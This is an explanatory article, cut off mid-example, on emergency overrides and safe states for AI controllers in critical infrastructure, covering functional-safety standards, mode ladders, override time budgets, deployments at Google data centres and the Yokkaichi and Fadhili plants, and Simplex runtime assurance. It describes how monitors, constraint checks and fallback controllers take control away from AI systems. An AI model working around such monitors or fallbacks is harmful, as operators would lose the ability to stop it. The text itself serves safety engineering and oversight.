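# Emergency override and safe-state procedures for AI systems in critical infrastructure

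## What an emergency override has to do

An emergency override is any action, by a person or machine, that takes control away from an AI system or limits it outside normal procedure. Overrides matter most in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water networks, chemical plants, transport fleets and other essential services. In some of these, an AI system now makes or recommends operating decisions. The system can break down, meet conditions its training never covered, or act on data an attacker has tampered with. The operator then needs a way to take over. Here, "operator" means the person or organisation that runs the infrastructure, not the company that supplies the model.

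An emergency override has to do more than take control from the AI system. People keep using water and electricity while the system is offline, so something else has to run the plant, and someone has to decide when the AI system can resume control. Engineers faced the same problem with conventional automation long before AI was involved. Most of the vocabulary comes from their discipline, functional safety, and conventional automation has the longest record of overrides that worked or failed.

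### The control stack

An AI system usually sets targets for an ordinary controller, which operates the equipment. In a hypothetical drinking-water tank, the AI system forecasts demand and electricity prices and picks a target water level for each hour. The controller compares the actual level with the target and opens or closes the inlet valve to match. A third system, independent of both, has its own level sensor and valve. It shuts off the inflow when the water reaches a fixed height, whatever target the AI system has chosen.

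The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main functional-safety standards, formally names the lower two in IEC 61511, its standard for the process industries (IEC, 2003). The ordinary controller is the "basic process control system". It receives signals from the process and the operator and sends signals that keep the process running as desired, but it performs none of the safety functions that have a rated integrity level (from 1 to 4, with 4 the most dependable). The "safety instrumented system" performs those functions and consists of sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as shut-off valves.

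The standard treats the safety instrumented system as one of several protection layers. Any independent mechanism that reduces risk can be a protection layer, including a relief valve, a limit on the size of a vessel that holds chemicals, or a written emergency plan. Honeywell's slide deck *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) lists the layers in the order they act as a level or pressure rises. The control system handles normal variation. The operator acts at the high alarm, and the safety system automatically shuts the process down at the trip level. Above that level, only a mechanical device remains to prevent an explosion.

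The order works only if the layers are independent. If the trip on the water tank took its reading from the controller's level sensor, one stuck sensor would leave the AI layer, the controller and the trip without a correct level reading. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

The stack also includes people. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) puts operations management at the top, followed by human operators, automated controllers and the physical process. Commands run down the stack and feedback runs up. An override is often a command that skips a level. For example, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes pilots who normally brake through an automatic system but can bypass it in an emergency and work the brakes directly.

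Standards bodies are still deciding whether AI may also be part of the safety system. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469, covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, is due for a third edition, and the draft scope on the site of BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into technology classes. The standard would apply to class I on its own, and to class II only together with extra requirements from another document. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and the 2010 edition remains current until then.

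### The safe state

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 1997), the final draft of the first edition of IEC 61508, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved", where safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. This definition is wider than "switched off". A note adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment, perhaps indefinitely. The draft also avoids the familiar term "fail safe", on the grounds that it is useful for fairly simple systems with well-defined ways of failing but inappropriate for the full range of complexity that the standard covers.

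If a large electric motor spins too fast, the safety system ends the danger by shutting it off. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* uses this example but makes an exception for a motor on a flying aeroplane. Much infrastructure is also dangerous to shut down. Shutting down a grid removes the risk of electrocution, but it leaves a hospital's ventilators without power once the back-up supply runs out.

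The water tank falls in between. Shutting the inlet removes the risk of a flood, and the town can use the stored water for a while. The closed inlet is a safe state only until the tank runs low, when it puts the town's water supply at risk.

For a service that cannot stop, the safe state usually means that a fallback controller runs the process, either simpler, trusted automation or a manual procedure. This fallback has to do more than an ordinary trip. IEC 61511 distinguishes "demand mode", where a broken safety function does harm only if the process or its controller also fails, from "continuous mode", where it leads to harm with no further failure. A high-level trip works in demand mode and may sit idle for years, while a fallback controller that is keeping a town supplied is much closer to continuous mode. IEC describes safety systems that provide continuous control as rare in the process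 industries and asks designers to treat each one as a special case.

### A ladder of modes

Operators rarely have to go straight from normal operation to shutdown, because they can first switch to a degraded mode, which is a defined way of running with reduced function. A generic scheme has six modes: normal, AI restricted, fallback automation, manual, shutdown and recovery. The names and number of modes vary by industry.

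For each mode, the procedure must specify four things. The entry criterion is the measured condition or decision that puts the system into the mode. The service floor is the minimum service that must continue in that mode. Operator authority defines who may do what. The exit criterion is the condition that must hold, often for a set time, before the system may leave the mode. The table gives all four for the imaginary tank, using illustrative figures.

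| Mode | Entry criterion | Service floor | Operator authority | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Duty manager has signed off recovery | Full supply | AI sets the target level; shift operator may override it | An entry criterion for another mode |
| AI restricted | Demand forecast wrong by 20% for an hour | Full supply | AI proposes targets; shift operator approves each one | Forecast error below 10% for 24 hours |
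| Fallback automation | Level passes the high alarm while the inlet is open, or AI output stops | Full supply, at higher energy cost | Controller holds a fixed level; AI cannot write to it | Cause found and corrected; go to recovery |
| Manual | Controller or its sensor is suspect | Hospital and fire mains at full pressure | Technician on site works the valve; control room directs | Controller passes its test and the level stays steady for two hours |
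| Shutdown | Water reaches the trip level, or duty manager orders it | Stored water, hospital first | Safety system shuts the inlet; only the duty manager may release it | Cause known, level back in range, or stock near its minimum and manual control ready |
| Recovery | Duty manager starts it | Full supply | AI runs without control, then proposes targets for approval | Seven days without a rejected target |

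Entry criteria should include measurements of the process as well as signs that the AI system is faulty. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat safety as keeping a process within set constraints, and point out that an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. A monitor that looks only for malfunctions would miss that case, but measuring the water level would catch it.

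An AI system's permissions should be easier to reduce than to restore. For autonomous robots, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that a confirmed breach of a threshold should narrow permissions automatically, but that only a human review can widen them again. Too tight a limit reduces efficiency somewhat and can be undone, whereas too loose a limit can cause irreversible damage. In the proposed recovery process, the system first plans actions that a person must confirm before they take effect. It then goes through a supervised trial, followed by an audit that must find the root cause. A system that has lost its authorisation altogether must also be certified again. *ARC-2* calls for this process to be written down because operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have a motive to hide faults. The proposal is so far a design argument, with no empirical validation and no specific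 threshold values.

The authority column is the easiest for organisations to leave blank. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI developers' published safety frameworks with related laws and reports. They found a named role that could expand a model's deployment, but none that could contract it or pause, restrict or reroute a system. They acknowledge that the developers may well have assigned these powers internally. AI developers also differ from utilities, but if a utility left the same gap, nobody would be clearly authorised to move its system down the ladder.

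Several operators who can each abort directly will act faster than a chain of command, but according to the *STPA Handbook*, this can lead to diffusion of responsibility, with each operator assuming that another has acted. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer.

### The time budget

How much time there is to lose depends on the process. Process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody intervenes, which is close to the definition in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of engineering users. The wording of IEC 61508 that Analog Devices quotes ends the period at the moment by which the corrective action must be complete. Both versions lead to the same rule, provided that the operator also counts the time the action needs to take effect:

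detection + decision + transfer + effect < process safety time

Suppose the AI layer sets a badly wrong target when the water is 2 m below overflow, and the level starts to rise by 0.1 m a minute, which gives a process safety time of 20 minutes. The high alarm is 0.4 m above the starting level, so detection takes 4 minutes. The shift operator needs 6 minutes to rule out a false alarm and decide. Locking out the AI layer and handing the valve to the fallback controller takes another 5 minutes, and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. The total is 18 minutes, so the water stops 0.2 m below overflow.

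If the operator spends five more minutes on the decision, perhaps trying to reach a manager, the total becomes 23 minutes and the tank overflows for the last three, even though every later step goes to plan.

The two minutes of slack also disappear if the tank fills a fifth faster. At 0.12 m a minute, water reaches the rim after 16.7 minutes, but the override finishes only after 17.3, even though the alarm comes sooner. EEMUA wants the safety system to be quick enough under worst-case conditions, and a human override should meet the same test, with the largest inflow, at night, and with one person on shift.

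An independent trip can stop the water in time if the operator takes too long. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine, divides process safety time into the time the process takes to reach the trip point and the response time that remains after it. If the trip is set 0.15 m below the rim and has a fast valve that closes in one minute, then at the original rate the water reaches the trip point after 18.5 minutes and stops rising at 19.5. The trip also works at the faster rate. It does not fire when the human override takes the planned 18 minutes, because the water then stops 5 cm below the trip point.

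Deciding whether to override takes up the largest share of this time budget and is often the easiest step to shorten. A written rule can let the shift operator cut off the AI layer at the high alarm without asking anyone. Automatic switching, as in the Simplex architecture, removes the human decision.

Sharma and Pursiainen set out four forms of oversight for AI in infrastructure, and the choice between them depends largely on speed. Balancing a grid within milliseconds has to run without a person in the loop, inside limits that the design enforces. During steady operation, a supervisor can watch and interrupt. Restoring service after a failure is slower and riskier, so a person should approve each action beforehand. In a large crisis, people set the goals and limits themselves. Most infrastructure will need more than one of these forms at a time. The paper gives reasons for matching the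 forms to these situations but does not test the proposal.

Slow detection can use up the time available for an override before anyone has a decision to make. Carlucci and colleagues list several gaps, including a 30-minute delay in monitoring AI coding agents, which is long compared with how fast the agents act. For the tank, a 30-minute delay in the warning would be one and a half times the process safety time.

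### How an override can itself be unsafe

An override is a control action like any other and can cause the harm it should prevent. Analysts can look for this systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis. They list every command that a person or machine can issue and ask when it would lead to a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* gives four possible answers and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes, which might fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

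For an order to cut off the AI layer and close the tank's inlet, the four come out as follows:

- Nobody gives the order. Two operators see the alarm, and each believes the other is dealing with it.
- Somebody gives it needlessly. A faulty sensor reads high, the operator shuts the inlet, and the tank drains during the morning peak.
- The order comes too late, as in the 23-minute case. (An order given too early, or steps taken in the wrong order, belong here too: the operator locks out the AI layer before checking that the fallback controller works.)
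- The override ends too soon or lasts too long. The AI layer gets its control back while the data that misled it are still wrong, or the inlet stays shut until the stored water runs out.

The handbook calls its four categories provably complete, though it splits the second one further to cover actions that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. For example, an override that blocks the AI layer from the valve but leaves it in charge of the pumps is too weak.

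In STPA, analysts must keep an item on the list even if another safeguard would catch it, because they assume the worst case, in which that safeguard may not work.

Reducing one of the first two failures increases the other, because a more sensitive entry criterion misses fewer real faults but produces more needless overrides. Real faults are rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Eide and Holt conclude that unreliable triggers should set off mild responses, such as closer monitoring or a narrower range of permitted actions, and that a hard response should wait for stronger evidence. They exempt absolute safety limits, such as a detected collision, which call for an immediate response. Their conclusion is a good argument for having an "AI restricted" rung. An operator who can only choose between full AI control and shutdown has reason to hesitate, which uses up part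 of the time budget.

### Emergency stops

Machinery standards distinguish more kinds of stop than most discussions of AI "kill switches" do. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, as Eide and Holt summarise it. Category 0 removes power at once and lets the machine come to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 slows the machine under control and then removes power. Category 2 also stops it under control but keeps the power on. The choice depends on a risk assessment, and no category is the default. A saw may call for category 0, while a crane that needs power to hold its load may be safer in category 2.

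Withdrawing an AI system's authority is different from all of these. Eide and Holt describe a robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair when its monitors detect a fault. Freezing the robot there could injure the patient. Their protocol first puts the robot in a restricted fallback mode and slows it down, then has it bring the patient to a supported position, and only then calls for a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within the allowed time, the robot makes a controlled stop. Power can still be cut immediately if an absolute limit is breached. The protocol doesn't specify times for its steps, so each operator would still have to work out a time budget like the one for the tank.

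Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". An emergency-stop button can't replace those measures because it does nothing until a person has noticed the danger, decided to act and reached the button, and by then the harm may have happened. A guard keeps hands out of the machine all the time, and an interlock acts automatically. The button is a backup for dangers that these measures fail to prevent.

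The same holds for a button that disconnects an AI system. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop that halts them in a safe state, but on the water tank such a button would not close the inlet valve. If the controller kept following the last target it had received, the water would keep rising with the AI layer switched off.

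## AI controllers in data-centre cooling and chemical plants

AI directly controls cooling equipment in Google's data centres and a distillation column in Japan. When an operator cuts off the AI layer, another controller has to set the targets, either conventional rules, as in the data centres, or a person at a console, as on the column. The companies involved have described, in differing detail, how staff can take back control.

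### One cycle of Google's cooling system

Servers turn the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs constant cooling from chillers, cooling towers, pumps and fans. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that staff found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The staff asked whether the system could save similar amounts of energy without people applying its settings. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling at several data centres directly.

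The system works in five-minute cycles:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that break a safety constraint or whose predicted effects are too uncertain. From the rest, it picks the ones that use the least energy.
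4. The local control system at the data centre checks the chosen actions against its own constraints, then carries them out.

Two of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list are already part of this cycle, and one of them is the double check. The cloud software applies constraints defined by the data centre's operators, and the local system applies a separate set, so a bug in the cloud could disable the first check and leave the second working. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the local check has its own sensors. If it doesn't, one faulty thermometer could make both checks fail, which would be a common cause failure.

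The other is the uncertainty estimate, which covers actions that would pass a constraint check but whose effects the networks can't predict well.

The system monitors itself continuously and switches automatically to a "neutral state" if the AI violates a safety constraint. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and their commands always take precedence over the AI's. When AI control ends, on-site rules and heuristics like those used in conventional automation run the cooling. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state or say how large a violation has to be to trigger it.

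They also list "constant communication" between the cloud and the data centre, but they tie the automatic switch only to constraint violations and don't describe what the local system does if the link drops. This gap matters because the neural networks run in the cloud. If the local system kept the last settings, these would become less suitable as the weather and server load changed. A timeout would solve the problem. For example, the local system could switch to its own rules after two missed cycles (ten minutes), which would count as detection time in the time budget.

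### Smooth transfer between controllers

Gamble and Gao describe the switch from AI control to the on-site rules as seamless, with no sudden changes to the cooling system, but they don't explain how it works. Control engineers call a smooth switch like this bumpless transfer. A common method is to have the standby controller track the equipment's current settings, so that its first command matches the active controller's last one. It then moves towards its own settings at a limited rate.

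Suppose the AI has set the chilled water to 50°F and the rules call for 44°F. An abrupt switch would put a sudden load on the chillers. Limiting the change to 1°F every five minutes reduces the strain, but the transfer then takes half an hour. That is fine if the operator left AI mode for routine maintenance. If the operator left because the servers were overheating, the slow transfer keeps them too warm for longer, and the half hour counts against the process safety time. The fallback controller therefore needs a faster rate for emergencies, or permission to skip the gradual change.

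Leaving AI mode also increases energy use. The improvement over the data centres' historical performance grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. If the rules perform as they did before AI control, returning to them would raise the energy needed for each unit of cooling by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Google had kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. This may explain why the 30% improvement is lower than the 40% for the recommendation system, though the two figures may not share a baseline.

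### A trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in far more detail. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, tested it on a university's chiller plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use.

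*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source establishing that it is. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm "similar to the one used" in the data centres, which is some evidence that the cooling used reinforcement learning, but they don't fully describe the data-centre version.

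Every five minutes, the system generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits on what it could command. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measurements that also had limits, such as water temperatures. The spread between the ten predictions served as the measure of uncertainty. For a measurement with an upper limit, a combination stayed in the running only if:

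average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

If the water-temperature limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, a combination with a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes because the total is 44.8°F, but one with a standard deviation of 0.8°F fails because the total is 45.3°F. The safety margin therefore grows when the networks disagree. From the remaining combinations, the system usually chose the one with the best energy prediction after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cycles, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to gather data.

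Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and the AI could take over only after the building-management operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or generated no action. Either the research team or Trane could also switch the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After that, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

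Some of the exits were unnecessary. Facility managers had never had to specify their constraints so exactly, and some of the constraints contradicted each other. In some cycles no action satisfied them all, so the AI had nothing to propose. The team worked with Trane to find and remove the conflicts. The unnecessary exits did little harm because the rules could run the plant well.

In the trial, one chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and the AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F too warm until the AI was retrained or the plant left AI mode. A plant can guard against this by leaving AI mode before recalibrating any sensor and testing the AI after the change.

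The AI saved about 9% of energy at the university and 13% in the mixed-use building, while meeting the limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Each test lasted three months, with the two controllers running the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller's effects lingered. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings would probably be larger compared with an average plant's controller.

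Luo and colleagues alternated days between the AI controller and the rule-based fallback to make the comparison fair, but this also tested the fallback. The rules took over dozens of times at each site, in varied weather, and ran the plant for a day each time. By the end, Trane knew that its fallback worked and how much more energy it used than the AI controller.

### The Yokkaichi distillation column

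The second deployment is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to keep the product pure, and the plant saves steam by heating the column with waste heat where it can. Rain and changes in air temperature disturb this balance. Conventional automation couldn't correct for these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

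The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller, known as FKDPP, to run only the parts of a distillation column that operators had controlled manually, according to an interview in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The impact of AI on industry* (2023). The controller first learned on a simulator of the plant, in about 30 trials according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The engineers then checked it against past and live data, including how it behaved when problems occurred, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

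*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes a period in which the AI advised the operator before it could move the valves itself. The operator decided whether to use each value the AI proposed. The software could only propose values within the equipment's safe operating range, and the interlocks and alarms were independent of it.

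The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that staff only had to monitor it and that all the product met the required standard. The run ended because the plant was due for maintenance. The test resumed afterwards and continued for almost a year, after which ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller (Yokogawa, 2023). Nearly all the evidence comes from Yokogawa and its customer, and both have an interest in presenting the project as a success.

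In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that if things go wrong they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation through the plant's control system. But one of them recalls that operators called him several times during the AI's 35-day run to ask whether it was OK to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of and this made them nervous.

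These calls suggest that the operators had a stop button but weren't sure they were allowed to use it. In the water-tank example, the tank overflowed during the five minutes spent trying to reach a manager. An operator's unease is also a poor entry criterion by itself, because unfamiliar valve movements could come from a fault or from a better method than the operators knew. A rule based on the column's level would be clearer and could let the operator stop the AI before phoning.

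The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its control system worked alongside emergency shut-off devices and fire protection. Yokogawa mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but doesn't publish them. The test is good evidence that the AI could run the column in changeable weather. But none of the accounts reports a trip or a malfunction, so the test provides little evidence of how well the staff would take over during a fault.

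When control of these two valves went back to "normal operation", that meant manual control, because the plant had never managed to automate them by conventional means. The main difference from Google's cooling system is that Google can fall back on automated rules, whereas Yokkaichi depends on people, who can get tired or forget. The plant's staff say that the AI can operate both valves at the same time and that a person can't.

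Yokogawa's two accounts also omit the test that an AI model had to pass before it could control the plant after maintenance or modification. In the first, the company cited the AI model's continued use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown as a sign of robustness. According to its later customer story, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the maintenance that ended the 35-day run. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

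### Where such controllers run now

The largest recent deployment in these sources is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported in October that several coordinated AI agents, using the same algorithm as at Yokkaichi, now directly control acid gas removal there, which uses an amine solution to strip gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The companies trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply.

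Early results show 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, around 5% lower electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system in detail at the time of the announcement, which doesn't specify when staff must take over or how.

The Yokkaichi controller is now a routine part of operations, and the plant's staff want to use the same approach in a later stage of production. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a standard process for installing controllers of this kind, from collecting plant data to running the model inside the plant's own control environment. Unlike Google's 2018 design, a controller that runs on site doesn't need a cloud link in every cycle, but it can still lose its sensors or its connection to the valves.

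In the last step of Yokogawa's roadmap for autonomous operations, the system would try to return to a steady state by itself even in unforeseen situations, leaving people to focus on "creating new value". Those are also the situations in which an operator would most want to take control from the AI, so a plant that takes this step will need a criterion for how long the operator should let the AI try before overriding it.

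### Which criteria are public

The published accounts are much clearer about who can stop the AI than about when to stop it. In this table, the entry criterion is what ends AI control and the exit criterion is what allows it to resume.

| Deployment | Entry criterion | Service floor | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Safety constraint violated, or operator's choice; no thresholds given | Not given | Not given |
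| Two commercial buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Constraint broken by more than a tolerable amount, no action available, or either party's choice; tolerance not given | Managers' comfort limits; only examples given, such as 45°F supply water | Trane flips the switch after a manual exit; conditions for doing so not given |
| Yokkaichi column (Yokogawa) | Staff may stop the AI; malfunction plans exist but are not public | AI keeps the level within 5% of target; no floor given for manual control | Not given |
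| Fadhili gas plant (Yokogawa) | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The companies may well have all of this in internal procedures, and they have some reason not to publish exact trip points. But unless the criteria are published, other operators can't learn from them and outsiders can't judge whether they are sound.

An earlier Japanese design illustrates a more specific entry criterion. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes describes a controller by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that would send its output directly to the plant. The software must show the message "this is an unknown field" when conditions are outside the range it was trained on. The developers must also keep the rate of missed warnings below a certain level, because a missed warning leaves the AI controlling the plant in conditions outside that range.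 The example doesn't specify that level or what the operator should do when the message appears.

Plants can record the missing steps in their existing hazard studies, in which engineers identify the ways a process can deviate from its design and decide how to respond to each. Japan's revised guidelines clarify how an AI safety evaluation relates to these conventional studies, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. A study could list "AI outside its trained range" as a deviation and name a person to respond within a set time.

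### Drills without the AI layer

A proposal for chemical plants goes further and would have them prove that they can run without AI. Each plant would set a period, such as 72 hours, and show in drills that its staff can keep the process within agreed limits for that long using only conventional tools. It would also measure how quickly staff reach stable manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes.

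Under this proposal, events such as corrupted sensor data, unstable commands or a process approaching a safety trip would always end AI control or limit the AI to giving advice. Console operators could act on these events without asking the AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off. After engineers had found the cause, the AI would return first as an adviser.

The main argument for drills is that people lose skills they don't use. Studies of other automated work support this, but there is little comparable evidence from chemical plants with AI, and the example used to illustrate the proposal is a hypothetical exercise. The concern fits Yokkaichi closely, because the fallback there is manual control and an operator who joined after 2022 may never have controlled those two valves for a whole shift.

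The AI's expected benefits could also weaken the manual fallback. According to the ministries' summary, the Yokkaichi system could reduce the number of people needed around the clock. If the plant makes that reduction, it may have too few people to operate manually, even if they all remember how. Staff also hope to hold the column's level within about 2% of the target instead of 5%, which would widen the gap between the AI's performance and what a person can do.

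#### Do independent safety systems already suffice?

Plant staff at Yokkaichi gave a version of this reply when they said they weren't worried about the AI because the plant had safety instrumentation. The reply is strong for the most serious accidents, because a shut-off device that works independently of the AI doesn't depend on the operator having practised. Drills can't replace such a device.

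A safety system can usually only stop the process. Stopping a plant that makes a raw material for rubber may cost a lot of money but do no other harm. A gas plant that supplies power stations may have to maintain a minimum supply, so someone has to be able to keep it running.

Poor manual control also means the safety system has to act more often. Suppose a trip fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the process reaches the trip point once in ten years, it will go past that point with nothing left to stop it about once in 1,000 years. If unpractised staff let the process reach the trip point every year, this will happen about once in 100 years, even with the same safety system. The rate of such failures therefore depends on how well people or software keep the process away from the trip point, as well as on the trip itself.

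#### What does it cost to run without optimisation?

At Yokkaichi, the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, so going back to manual control would raise steam use by about two-thirds. A 72-hour drill takes up 0.8% of a year. One drill a year would therefore add about 0.55% to the column's annual steam use, if the old figures still hold.

The risks of a manual-control drill are probably a bigger drawback than the steam it uses. The drill could bring back the occasional, brief upsets the column used to have under manual control and spoil some of the product. It could also cause the kind of incident it is meant to prepare for, because people who are out of practice take over a working process.

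A plant can reduce the cost of practising manual control by starting on a simulator. Yokogawa's method already requires a simulator to train the AI, and operators could train on the same one. They could practise responding to sensor failures and bad AI commands that nobody would want to create on a real column. But a simulator can't show whether the night shift has enough people or whether the boilers can still supply the extra steam that manual control needs. If the plant has since committed that steam to another unit, manual control may no longer be possible.

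Answering those questions requires a live drill, which may be best held just before planned maintenance. ENEOS Materials ran the AI for its first 35 days in that period. If the drill goes badly, the plant can begin its shutdown early and lose only a few days of production.

A full drill is less necessary where the fallback is automatic, as in the two cooled buildings. The operator can switch to the rules for one day a month and check that they still work. In the building where the AI saved 13%, this would give up about one-thirtieth of the saving, or 0.4% of the energy that the rules would use, which is a small enough loss to justify the test.

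## Automatic switching to a trusted controller: the Simplex architecture

Some processes go wrong faster than any operator can react, so their override has to be automatic. The Simplex architecture is a widely used design for this. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified. A decision module checks the process at short intervals and chooses which of the two controls it. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, a general term for mechanisms that check a controller's commands while it runs and replace or change unsafe ones.

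Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software without stopping the plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a process improvement that worked on a pilot plant but that the factory never adopted, because the last attempt to change the control code had shut the process down. Running three copies of the software and voting on their outputs wouldn't have helped. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new version outvotes the old one even if it has a bug. Simplex lets the old and new controllers give different commands, as long as both keep the plant within its safety limits.

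The same arrangement suits AI controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment can't anticipate everything such a system will encounter, and it uses Simplex to handle what they miss.

### Why the baseline controller is simple

Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Lui Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, gives a formula for the chance that a program works correctly:

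R = e^(−C/E)

C is the program's complexity and E is the effort that goes into developing it. (The full formula also has a constant and the running time, which are both 1 here.)

Suppose a team has 10 units of effort and the full program has a complexity of 1. A single version works 90% of the time. If the team writes three separate versions, each gets a third of the effort and works 74% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 83% of the time, which is worse than the single version. The team does much better if it spends 7 units on the full program and 3 on a fallback with a tenth of the complexity. The full program then works 87% of the time and the fallback 97%, and both fail in about 0.4% of cases.

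The comparison assumes that faults are independent and that a perfect check detects when the main program is wrong. Sha acknowledged that neither condition is easy to achieve, so the percentages are a reason to spend effort on a simple fallback but not an estimate of real failure rates.

The output of some programs is easy to check. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, a short check tests whether the result is in order, and a slower, verified program takes over if the check fails or time runs out. A command to a plant is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. But the decision module can check whether the baseline controller could still recover the plant afterwards, and allow the command if it could.

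The Boeing 777, which uses conventional automation, follows this principle. Its normal controller runs complex software that was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses 747 control laws with over 25 years of service. Sha's rule is that the normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary controller can stabilise it.

### The recoverable region

A state of the process is admissible if it is within all the safety limits. It is recoverable if the baseline controller, taking over at that moment, would keep the process within the limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in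 time.

The decision module therefore has to switch before the process leaves the recoverable region, because waiting until the safety limit would be too late. At each check, it determines whether the process could leave the region before the next check. If so, it switches to the baseline controller immediately.

For many systems, engineers describe the region with a single inequality:

x′Px ≤ 1

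Here x is the list of measurements, given as distances from the desired operating point, and x′ is the same list written as a row. P is a table of numbers that sets the shape of the region, which is an ellipse for two measurements and an ellipsoid for more. In the method described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), engineers approximate the plant with linear equations, and an optimisation program then calculates P and the baseline controller together. Under that controller, the value of x′Px always falls, so a process that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside and settles at the operating point.

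Hobbs and colleagues work through a case with two measurements, a position p and a speed v, each with limits of −1 and 1. The baseline controller acts like a spring and a damper, and the inequality becomes:

1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v² ≤ 1

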